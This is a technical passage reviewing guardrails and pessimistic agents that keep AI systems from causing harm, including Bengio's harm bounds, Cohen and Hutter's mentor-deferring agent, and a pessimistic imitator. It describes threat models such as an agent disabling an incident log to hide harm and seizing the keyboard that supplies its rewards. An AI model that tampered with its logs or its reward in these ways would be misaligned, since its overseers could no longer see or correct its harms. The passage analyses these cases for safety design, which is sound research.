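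Ville's inequality, from 1939, completes the proof. If a quantity is never negative and never rises in expectation, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. Suppose you buy a share whose price never rises in expectation, and plan to sell it if the price reaches 20 times what you paid. If the probability of that were above 1/20, you would profit on average, which is impossible with such a share.

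With k = 1/δ, the inequality implies that the true model's weight has probability at most δ of ever falling below δ times its prior weight. This bound covers the agent's whole life, not just one step. Statisticians use the same argument to build ranges for an unknown quantity that stay valid however long they collect data, as in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020).

The running total in the α rule never exceeds 1, so any model with a weight of at least α is in the plausible set. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For a prior weight of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005. The same reasoning works for the β rule, where β has to be above 0.9995.

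Bengio and colleagues show with an example that no better general limit on how far the true model's weight can fall is possible. In the example, the true model gives the first observation a probability of δ, and the only other model gives it a probability of 1. After that, both make identical predictions. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, its weight has a 5 percent chance of dropping to about 0.0005 at the first step and staying there, because no later observation can distinguish the two models.

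Designers have to set α without knowing which model is true, and so without knowing its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below that weight, but they have no general method for estimating the weight. They suggest that the mentor could act alone for a while first, and the posterior weight at the end would serve as the new prior. If each observation refutes half of the remaining weight on rival models, five observations raise the true model's weight from 0.01 to about 0.24, and α can then be as high as 0.012. But if each rival differs from the truth on just one occasion, the weight rises very slowly.

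### From the plausible set to a bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2024 and in conference proceedings in 2025, treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. Given the history and a proposed action, each world model gives a probability of harm. If the true model is in the plausible set, its probability can't be higher than the highest one in the set. So if α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

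true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any plausible model

A *guardrail* is a program that checks each proposed action and rejects it if the estimated risk is above a limit C. Suppose the four models of the folder give deletion a 0.1, 0.2, 2 and 90 percent chance of harm. Their weighted average is 9.4 percent, so with a limit of 10 percent, a guardrail that uses the average allows the deletion, while one that uses the highest plausible value rejects it.

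In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio contrasts this guardrail, which assesses each action when it comes up, with safety tests, which try an AI system on selected cases. A system that passes the tests may still do harm in a case the testers didn't think of, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

The risk δ applies once over the agent's lifetime, but each action can add a risk of up to C. To keep the total risk from 10,000 actions to 1 percent, not counting δ, designers would need to set C at one in a million. The bound is therefore useful for rare catastrophes only if every plausible model assigns ordinary actions a tiny probability of harm.

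Bengio and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't require a plausible set. For each model, the guardrail multiplies the posterior weight by the probability of harm. It then divides the largest product by δ times the true model's prior weight. With the same prior weight of 0.01 and δ of 0.05, the divisor is 0.0005, so a model with a posterior weight of 0.1 and a 1 percent probability of harm gives a bound of 2. That bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The version with a plausible set avoids this problem, but approximating that set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

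### What changes when observations are independent

A stronger result holds under realizability if observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two models describe the same distribution. With probability 1, the true model's posterior weight then tends to 1, so after some number of observations N it remains the most likely model.

From then on, a guardrail can rely on a single cautious model, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. This model's probability of harm is at least as high as the true model's. If it were lower, the true model, which would also have the larger weight, would have the larger product and would have been chosen instead.

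This guardrail needs neither α nor an estimate of the true model's prior weight. But nobody can tell when N has passed, and the result gives no protection before then. The wait is longer when the models' predictions are more similar. Suppose a command fails once in 1,000 uses, while a false model predicts one failure in 100 and starts with 100 times the true model's weight. Each use shifts the logarithm of the ratio between the weights by about 0.0067 on average in the true model's favor, so the two weights become equal after about 680 uses.

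Independence is also unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. With dependent data, the true model may never become the most likely one, as the example with one informative observation shows. The α rule avoids this problem because the true model only has to keep a modest share of its prior weight. The rule also gives protection starting at the first step.

Both results depend on realizability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two models of it, biased equally in opposite directions. Even with independent tosses, the agent forever switches between being almost certain of one wrong model and almost certain of the other. If the two models disagreed about whether an action was harmful, the guardrail's verdict could switch too.

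### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds in the earlier game with fatal explosions, which is simple enough to compute the posterior exactly. The game is a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. There are ten arms, and each has ten features that are randomly present or absent. A hidden random list determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of features present that count, and each actual reward adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

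The agent sees the arms' features but not the hidden list, and starts by giving equal weight to all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. It chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected reward. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, but ends early if a single reward exceeds a fixed limit and the bandit explodes. The researchers set this limit at the average reward expected from the best arm in a random game, so pursuing reward also raises the risk of an explosion.

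The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several values of the rejection limit C. An episode also ended if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

| Guardrail | Probability of explosion that it compares with C |
|---|---|
| Cheating | The true one, which a real guardrail would not know |
| Posterior predictive | The average over all hypotheses, weighted by posterior weight |
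| Independent-data | The one given by the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and probability of harm |
| Plausible-set | The highest one given by any hypothesis in the plausible set |

The cheating guardrail almost eliminated deaths when C, the limit on risk at each step, was small enough, but many agents died when C was 0.1. Even perfect knowledge of the risk is little help if the limit is too high, because a 10 percent risk at each step adds up over 25 steps. The posterior predictive guardrail also prevented deaths at small values of C and allowed many at larger ones, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

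The plausible-set guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the set contained little more than the most likely hypothesis, so the guardrail rejected few arms and the agent often died. These risks increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the reward began to fall at high α because so many agents died early. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even at larger values of C. Intermediate values gave no consistent advantage over the posterior predictive guardrail. The independent-data guardrail was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α, although the game breaks both of the independent-data guardrail's assumptions.

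The set-up explains much of this caution. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem's guarantee applies only if α is below that. At the first step, all the lists have the same weight, and any such α keeps all 1,024. One of these lists counts every feature, which gives each arm the highest average reward it could have. The guardrail therefore starts by using the highest possible risk of explosion for every arm, and if it rejects all of them, the agent never gathers the evidence that would rule out some of the lists.

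In a separate test, the researchers measured how loose the bound was. An agent chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no deaths. The theorem implies that the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. That probability is at least about 90 percent for α = 0.0001, but for α = 0.01 the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative. At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires.

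Most of these overestimates concerned fairly safe arms. For arms with a true explosion risk of 50 percent, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large. A guardrail can therefore overestimate risk in most cases and still often underestimate it for the dangerous actions it is meant to stop.

The guardrail can also be too cautious, and more data doesn't always fix this. For example, a world model might predict that the first deletion on 29 February will destroy the server, and years of harmless deletions on other dates cannot refute it. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit such overestimates of harm, but suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. In the bandit game, when the guardrail rejected all ten arms, a mentor could have chosen one so that the agent kept learning.

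### Later guardrails that use an average

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail as one use of "Scientist AI", a system meant to make predictions without pursuing goals. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability is too high. It could also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because a probability that depends on an impossible premise is undefined. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, expects it to oversee AI agents.

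*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design, in which the guardrail averages the probability of harm over the posterior instead of using the highest plausible estimate. The guardrail compares the probability p of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if the system withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set margin.

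Measuring average risk in log-odds makes it more sensitive to minority models. In the folder example, the average risk of deletion was 9.4 percent. If leaving the folder alone carried a risk of 0.1 percent, deletion would raise the log-odds by about 4.6, while doubling the risk to 0.2 percent would raise them by only 0.7. But a small enough minority still has little influence. Suppose a single model with a weight of 0.0005 gives deletion a 100 percent chance of causing harm, and the others predict no added risk. The log-odds then rise by only about 0.4, whereas a plausible-set guardrail with α = 0.0004 would put the risk at 100 percent.

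The earlier bound assumes that the guardrail has the correct posterior and covers the case where the true model has little weight in it. The theorem in the 2026 paper covers a different danger, that training could produce a predictor that departs from the posterior in a coordinated way that hides harm. The probability of this is at most the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training error before training begins, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

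The theorem assumes a limit on the second number, and the argument that both numbers are small is largely informal. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than the real world. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the posterior may underestimate it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues treat this possible underestimate as a separate question that their theorems don't settle.

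### Harm that nobody records

A guardrail also depends on how the agent learns that harm has occurred. Suppose the server keeps an incident log, and the agent treats its entries as observations of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two world models that differ only in whether an entry means that harm has occurred or just that the log has recorded harm.

As long as the log works, both models make the same predictions, so the ratio between their weights never changes and the agent can't tell them apart. The result for independent data doesn't apply here, because it assumes that no two models describe the same distribution.

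If the log fails, the evidence favours the wrong model. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of a season and also disables the log, which then shows no incident. If the first model gave that log result a probability of 1 percent and the second 99 percent, the first model's weight falls by a factor of 99 relative to the second's. After three such deletions, the factor is almost a million. An agent that relied on the second model would conclude that deleting files is harmless as long as it disables the log first.

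The plausible set can prevent the first incident. If α is small enough, both models are probably still in the set at that point. If the first model also counts tampering with the log as harm, it assigns a high probability of harm to any action that would disable the log. The guardrail then rejects the action, even though the second model predicts no recorded harm.

This protection depends on the first model staying in the set. A log that stops working by itself, perhaps because a disk is full, could miss real harm and lower that model's weight without any tampering by the agent. Designers would also have to include in the hypothesis class a model that treats tampering as harmful, and give it enough prior weight.

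Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to build the distinction into the training data. If an operator writes that no files were lost, the data contain the statement "the operator wrote that no files were lost". That no files were lost is a separate statement, and the system has to assign it a probability. A single fact can explain many reports, so if editors complain about missing scenes and the backups have shrunk, the best explanation may be that the operator was wrong.

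This helps only if the harm leaves some other trace in the data. The researchers also acknowledge that a trained network might contain information about harm that it can't express in words, so asking it whether files were lost might not reveal that information.

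## A reinforcement learner that plans for the worst plausible world

Unlike a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm, the pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020 needs no account of what harm is. It receives ordinary rewards and avoids disasters by judging each plan using the plausible world model that predicts the least reward from it.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy π in a world model ν is a weighted average of the rewards that ν predicts if the agent follows π from now on, with later rewards counting less:

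V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) · expected value of (r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after that, and γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of 0.6 has a value of 0.6.

### One step of the agent

At each time step, the agent follows this procedure.

1. It forms the plausible set by the β rule, so that the set covers more than a share β of the posterior weight.
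2. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any model in the plausible set predicts. It selects the policy whose lowest value is highest, and calls that number Y, the *pessimistic value*.
3. It draws one world model at random from the whole class, and one *mentor model*, a hypothesis about how the mentor chooses actions. The chance of drawing a model equals its posterior weight. The agent then computes X, the value of following the mentor model in that world.
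4. It draws a random positive number Z, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2.
5. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it asks the mentor to choose the action. Otherwise it takes the next action of the policy it selected in step 2.

The random draw in step 3 is a version of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. Because the noise Z is sometimes tiny, even a small advantage of the mentor leads to a query if it lasts. Z also sometimes exceeds 1, which X never does, so the agent keeps acting alone and learning what its own policy leads to.

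The unlabelled folder on the server shows how the rule works. The table gives each option's value on the scale from 0 to 1.

| What the folder holds | Weight | Delete | Compress | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Scratch files | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Old drafts | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| The only copy of a season | 0.10 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers all four world models. The worst case is 0 for deleting, 0.65 for compressing and 0.40 for leaving the folder alone, so the agent plans to compress and Y is 0.65. Suppose that only one mentor model remains, in which the editor deletes such folders. If the agent draws the duplicates model, X is 0.90, and there is a 12.5 percent chance that Z is smaller than the gap of 0.25 between X and Y. Averaged over all four world models, the agent has a 9 percent chance of querying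 the mentor; otherwise it compresses the folder without asking.

The agent therefore does not query the mentor just because its models disagree. Deleting is the best action under three models and the fourth predicts disaster from it, but the agent has an acceptable alternative and usually takes it. The agent can also ask when the same action is best under every model. Suppose that action is compressing, and the editor would compress too, but the predicted value ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. If the agent draws the most optimistic model, it has a 30 percent chance of asking, and the answer is the action it would have chosen anyway. A query is certain only when the pessimistic value is 0, which happens when, for every policy, some plausible model predicts no reward ever again.

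Nobody could run this agent exactly. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating it examines every possible future up to a horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps, which gives about 10²⁷⁶ futures even with only two actions and two possible outcomes per step. In a post about the design, Cohen suggests replacing the minimum in step 2 with an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes such an adversary as a learner whose world model must fit the data almost as well as the best one does.

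### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, both assuming realizability for the mentor's policy and the true world model μ. The main result is that, with probability 1, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the value of the agent's own policy never falls more than ε below the mentor's.

The proof starts with the lemma that, with probability 1, each world model either loses all its posterior weight in the limit or has predictions that converge to the true world's, given how the agent actually behaves. The limits of the weights add up to 1, so eventually the plausible set contains only models that predict the agent's future accurately. These models can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

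Suppose that the mentor's value exceeded the agent's by 0.07 infinitely often. The posterior weights of the true world and the true mentor policy never approach zero, so the agent would keep sampling both and keep asking the mentor to act. It would repeatedly see the mentor act for one step, then for two steps in a row, and eventually for any number k in a row. All plausible models would become accurate about a plan that follows the mentor's policy for k steps and then the agent's.

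The agent could carry out that plan itself. It chose a different policy because that policy's worst case was at least as good, so the plan can't be noticeably better. The mentor's advantage must then come from rewards more than k steps away, but discounting limits how much those rewards can add. With γ = 0.9, rewards from 50 steps ahead onwards add at most about 0.005 to the value, which is too little to explain an advantage of 0.07, so the supposition is false.

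The other result is that the probability of a query falls to zero. The argument about the mentor's advantage applies to every pair of world model and mentor model that keeps some weight in the limit, so any amount by which X exceeds Y shrinks to zero for these pairs. As that gap shrinks, the noise Z is rarely smaller than it. If Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, a gap of 0.01 leads to a query only 0.5 percent of the time. The agent draws all other pairs less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also require every actual reward to exceed some fixed positive number, so that the pessimistic value is 0 on only finitely many steps.

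Neither result limits how long this takes. Both would still hold if the agent queried its mentor at almost every step for the first billion years. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds but knew of none for agents in such general environments, except for predicting the consequences of the agent's own policy.

As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already destroyed the server can easily match the mentor's performance. A separate theorem covers such losses.

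### A copy of the world in which reward ends

The safety theorem is about an *event* E, which is a set of histories that each end with an action. E happens when the history up to and including the latest action is in this set. On the server, E could be sending a command that erases the backup disk.

For any such event, Cohen and Hutter construct a copy of the true world μ, called μ_E. The copy makes exactly the same predictions as μ until E happens. After that, it predicts a reward of zero forever. As long as E has not happened, the two models give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes. That ratio is

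c_E = w(μ_E) / w(μ)

where w(μ_E) and w(μ) are the prior weights of the copy and the true model. A false alarm that no experience can refute was a nuisance for a guardrail, as with the model that predicted disaster on 29 February. Here it protects against events that the designers never thought of.

The proof then has five steps.

1. By the supermartingale argument given earlier for the plausible set, the true model's weight stays above δ·w(μ) forever with probability at least 1 − δ.
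2. In that case, the copy's weight stays above δ·c_E·w(μ) until E happens.
3. The plausible set contains every model whose weight is above 1 − β. If 1 − β is at most δ·c_E·w(μ), the copy therefore stays in the set until E happens.
4. According to the copy, any policy whose next action causes E has a value of 0, so its worst case is also 0.
5. If some other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If no policy does, the pessimistic value is 0 and the agent asks the mentor.

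Taking the smallest δ that step 3 allows gives the bound:

probability that the agent never causes the first occurrence of E ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 0.001 and the copy has a tenth of that, so c_E is 0.1. To limit the chance of failure to 1 percent, designers need 1 − β to be at most 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in a million, so β must be at least 0.999999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a lower bound on the probability of 1 − 500 = −499, which guarantees nothing.

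The required β depends heavily on the copy's weight. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, an event that takes 20 bits to describe has a c_E of about one in a million.

| Prior weight of the true world | c_E | β needed for a 1 percent chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999999 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9995 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.99999999999 |
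| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.999999995 |

The same 1 percent chance of failure covers every event whose copy has a c_E of at least 0.1, rather than adding up across events. If the true model's weight never falls too low, all of those copies stay in the plausible set. But no β below 1 covers every event. Prior weights sum to 1, so if there are infinitely many events, most of their copies must have very little weight.

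Here too, an initial period in which the mentor acts alone could help, by moving the designers from the first row of the table to the second. The help is limited because the mentor's actions cannot separate the true world from the copies for events that have not happened. If these copies together start with four times the true model's weight, the true model's weight can't rise above 0.2 until some of the events occur.

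### Which harms the theorem covers

The agent must be able to compute whether E has happened. Cohen and Hutter assume that the hypothesis class contains all world models that run within certain time and memory limits, and checking for E must fit within those limits too. For example, if a model may use on the order of t² operations by step t, each check may use on the order of t. Designers never have to describe E to the agent, but before they can choose β, they need an upper limit on E's complexity and some idea of its copy's prior weight.

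The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. Suppose E is the appearance of a disaster report in the server's log. If the agent deletes files at step 10, the report will appear at step 11 whatever action is taken then. Every policy now has a worst case of zero, so the agent asks the mentor, who takes action 11. The theorem holds because the agent didn't take the action that completed E, but the files are gone. Cohen points out that "taking an action that will probably cause E later" is also an event. If the agent can compute whether this event occurs, the theorem applies to the deletion too. But predicting a disaster may take far more computation than recognising one.

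Once E has happened, the copy is useless. It predicted zero reward, so its weight drops to zero at the next observation, when the agent receives more than zero. If the editor erases one backup disk, no copy protects against the event "someone erases a backup disk" any longer. The event "someone erases a backup disk for the second time" still has a copy, and narrower events, such as erasing the last remaining backup, may have one too. These events take longer to describe, so protecting against them usually requires a β even closer to 1.

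The theorem also places no limit on what the mentor does. If the mentor would eventually send the fatal command, the agent may defer just when the mentor would send it, and afterwards the harm has a precedent. But if the mentor can be trusted never to cause E, the theorem implies that E probably never happens.

Cohen and Hutter derive a broader corollary from this. If the agent can compute whether the mentor would ever take a given action in a given situation, then the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 1 as β approaches 1. Here, "would never take" means that the mentor takes the action with probability exactly zero, so the corollary does not cover an editor who sends the fatal command by mistake once in a million cases.

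### The mentor who flips a coin

An agent need not behave just like its mentor, even when β is very close to 1. Cohen and Hutter show this with a simple example in which there are two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and so earns 0.75 on average.

However high β is, the agent plays heads more than half the time in the long run. By the performance theorem, its value must eventually be at least about 0.75 at every step, including steps on which it is about to play tails. With γ = 0.9, a sequence that starts with tails and then alternates has a value of only about 0.737, because the lower reward comes first and counts for more. After each tails, the agent must therefore soon play enough heads to make up for it.

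With the agent in charge, an observer who tests whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads will eventually be 99 percent sure that it is biased. If the mentor made every choice, this would happen only with some small probability.

The observer's conclusion is an event that the agent can compute, so the safety theorem applies to it. If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably won't make the choice that first convinces the observer. Some choice has to, so the mentor probably makes it, by flipping heads when queried after the agent has already played too many heads. A mentor's harmless action can thus complete an event that the agent's earlier actions nearly brought about. This doesn't matter for a biased coin, but it would if the event were the last of many small deletions that together ruin an archive.

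The example also shows that the agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter expect this on harder tasks too, though their argument is informal. An agent with β = 0.99 should act on any regularity that the data support with more than 99 percent confidence, and they think people very often miss such regularities.

### Tampering with reward

Another corollary of the safety theorem is that the agent has nothing to gain from causing E while the copy μ_E is in the plausible set, because every policy has a pessimistic value of 0 once E has happened. This holds even if E would be a step towards some other goal, and it matters most for an agent that could seize control of its own reward.

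Suppose operators in Oxford type the agent's rewards on a keyboard. Two world models explain the rewards equally well. In the satisfaction model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In the keyboard model, it depends only on which keys someone presses. The table gives made-up values for two policies.

| World model | Weight | Do the work | Seize the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
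| Satisfaction | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Worst case | | 0.7 | 0.1 |

An agent that averages over the models seizes the keyboard. An agent less sure of the keyboard model might still seize the keyboard once to learn which model is right. When β is at least 0.8, the pessimistic agent keeps both models in its plausible set and does the work, because seizing the keyboard is worth only 0.1 in the worst case.

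Cohen thinks that this kind of protection needs a much lower β than a strong guarantee from the safety theorem does. The satisfaction model is a natural explanation of the data, whereas the theorem relies on a copy of the world made for one particular event. But if an operator hits the wrong key and a dissatisfied team awards a high reward by mistake, the keyboard model gains weight relative to the satisfaction model. Cohen and Hutter treat the argument as a motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have solved the problem. They think people should demand more rigour from a reassuring argument like this one than from the worrying argument it answers.

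### Whether a safe agent would still be useful

A higher β makes the agent safer, but the agent then needs more observations before it acts alone. Cohen expects a higher β also makes the agent less likely to outperform its mentor, though he has no proof. He writes that he does not know how useful the agent would be with a β high enough for people to be confident in its safety, and that such an agent might never become much better than a human.

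Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, went further in a comment on Cohen's post and suggested that an agent with a safe β might end up always deferring to the mentor. The performance theorem rules out literally always deferring, since the probability of a query falls to zero for any β below 1. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so an agent could still ask at nearly every step for as long as anyone used it.

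Shah's summary also overstates the result by saying that the agent queries its mentor finitely many times. A query probability that approaches zero doesn't guarantee this. If the probability at step t were 1/t, the agent would ask about 14 times in its first million steps and 21 times in its first billion, and the total would grow without limit.

More broadly, Shah doubts whether any method that uses no knowledge of human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. He raises the same objection to impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. But he agrees with the basic idea that an AI system could avoid the worst outcomes just by not doing anything drastic in unfamiliar situations.

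The safety theorem supports this doubt because it does not distinguish between good and bad events. There is also a copy of the world in which the first use of a better compression format ends reward forever. If that event is as simple to describe as erasing the backups, a β that stops the agent from being the first to erase them also stops it from being the first to use the format. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing more wisely among things the mentor has done before, as with the coin. It can also try new things that are so complicated to describe that the corresponding copies of the world have almost no weight, but the theorem offers no protection if those things turn out badly.

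One reply is that a period in which the mentor acts alone lowers the β that designers need, and a mentor who tries more things sets a precedent for more harmless actions. Another is that designers might accept less than the full guarantee if Cohen is right that a moderate β is enough to prevent tampering. Cohen's later doctoral thesis (2023) defends pessimism as a viable path to safe artificial agents, provided the agents measure their own uncertainty well.

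*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, which Cohen wrote with Aram Ebtekar, makes the trade-off more explicit. Its agent averages over all world models instead of looking for the worst one. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. If the agent gives probability p to a reward of −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·p. A mentor takes over whenever the value is −1 or lower, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor.

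If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the agent never causes E before a mentor does. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. This guarantee holds with certainty and does not depend on the prior weight of the true world. For repeated harms, an L about 120 times as large ensures that the agent causes none of the first ten occurrences of E. But each additional bit in K(E) doubles the L that designers need. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop it.

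Unlike the 2020 results, these come with rates. The constant that limits the expected number of safety deferrals is

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ))

With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.001, this is about 690,000 steps. The performance theorem limits the sum over T steps of the squared shortfalls relative to the best mentor. One term in the limit is 6(L + 1)²·T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can never exceed T, and the limit is informative only when it is below T. With L = 1,000, T must be more than 2 × 10²⁰ steps for that to happen, which is nearly seven billion years at a thousand steps per second.

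## An imitator that acts only as far as all plausible models of the mentor agree

The pessimistic agent has to predict how the world will respond to its actions and how much reward will follow. An agent that only tries to imitate its mentor needs neither prediction. Cohen and colleagues designed such an *imitator* in 2021 and published the final version in 2022. It uses the α rule to choose a set of plausible mentor models. The true mentor model must have positive prior weight, but the environment can be anything.

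Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the environment could be reset. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients and cannot restart a relationship with any of them.

### One step of the imitator

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible mentor model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the mentor.

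Suppose the agent on the server finds another unlabelled folder and has three plausible models of what the editor would do with it.

| Mentor model | Weight | Compress | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely deletes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sometimes deletes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Often deletes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The imitator compresses the folder with probability 0.6, deletes it with probability 0.1 and asks the editor with probability 0.3. If it asks and the editor deletes the folder, Bayes' rule changes the weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. If the imitator acts alone, the weights stay the same, because its own choice provides no evidence about the editor.

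The imitator does not ask merely because the mentor's behavior is random. If every plausible model predicts that the editor deletes half of all such folders, the imitator also deletes half of them and never asks. But if even one plausible model gives deletion a probability of zero, the imitator never deletes a folder by itself. The imitator also does not take the stakes into account, so it asks about a disputed file name as readily as about a disputed deletion.

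### From summed cubes to a number of queries

Let θₜ be the probability that the imitator asks at step t, A the number of possible actions, and w the prior weight of the true mentor model. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected value of (θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …) ≤ C, where C = (A/α³) · (24/w + 12)

The proof begins with a predictor that is given the mentor's action at every step. If it averages the n most likely models, weighted by their posteriors, its squared errors add up to at most 6/w + 3 in expectation, however long it runs. Every plausible model has a weight of at least α in one of these averages, so it can't be badly wrong for long unless an average is wrong too. The bound for a single plausible model is larger than the bound for the averages by a factor of order 1/α². There are at most 1/α plausible models, so covering all of them adds another factor of 1/α, which brings the total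 to order 1/α³.

The squared disagreement among plausible models has a finite sum for a predictor that always sees the mentor's choice. The imitator sees that choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. Its expected progress is therefore proportional to θ · θ², so the theorem bounds the sum of θ³ instead of θ².

A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries, but it limits how fast they accumulate. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a list of probabilities is at most the cube root of the average of their cubes. Over T steps, the cubes average at most C/T, so the expected number of queries is at most

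T · (C/T)^(1/3) = C^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

If C were 1,000, the imitator would make at most 100,000 queries in its first million steps (10 percent) and 10 million in its first billion (1 percent). The formula is uninformative until T exceeds C, because the limit it gives is larger than T, the total number of steps.

In practice, C is very large. The other guarantees require α to be smaller than w, so C is at least of order 1/w⁴, and halving the true model's prior weight can multiply C by 16. Even with two actions, two equally likely mentor models and an α of 0.005, C is 960 million. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a weakness. They proved the bound in a roundabout way and do not know whether a better one exists.

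### Events that the mentor would rarely cause

The same supermartingale argument used for world models shows that the true mentor model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it is in the set, the imitator by itself never gives an action more probability than the mentor would. Asking the mentor adds θ times the mentor's probability, so the total is at most 1 + θ times the mentor's probability. In the folder example, if the editor deletes with probability 0.1 and θ is 0.3, the imitator's total probability of deletion is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, or 1.3 times the editor's.

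These factors multiply over many steps. If θ were 0.01 on each of 1,000 steps, an event could be up to about 21,000 times as likely as under the mentor. An accident with a one-in-a-billion chance under the mentor would then have a probability of at most about 2 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the environment and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The actual theorem is much weaker because it limits the cubes of θ only on average. A bad event might occur mainly in histories where the imitator has asked for unusually long, and in those histories the factors could multiply to something far larger. Let p be the probability that the mentor, always acting alone, would cause some event within T steps. Let q be the probability that the imitator's run includes the event while the true model stays plausible throughout. Then

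q · exp(−T^(2/3) · (C/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p

Cohen and colleagues solve this inequality for an upper limit on q. The limit goes to zero as p does, but for very small p it shrinks only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³. Halving the limit requires a p with about 26 percent more zeros after the decimal point.

The guarantee is much better when p = 0, because q is then 0 as well. If the mentor would never take some action, the probability that the imitator ever takes it is at most α/w, a bound that does not involve C.

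### The travel agency

To illustrate the imitator, Cohen and colleagues simulated an employee of an expensive travel agency who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and an Instagram-friendly look. She chooses intuitively, saying yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client.

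A mentor model is a list of twelve such probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 models, all with the same prior weight. The employee can choose one of 16 combinations of features or do nothing, which makes 17 possible actions. At each step, the first client needs a restaurant with probability 1/4, and each of the other two needs one with probability 1/16.

A client quits if some other set of four probabilities makes the recommendations so far more than 100 times as likely as the right set does. A client who always requires a Michelin star therefore quits at the first recommended restaurant without one.

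With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. All the models agree on doing nothing when no client needs a restaurant, so the queries arose only among the roughly 12,300 requests, of which the employee handled about 4 percent.

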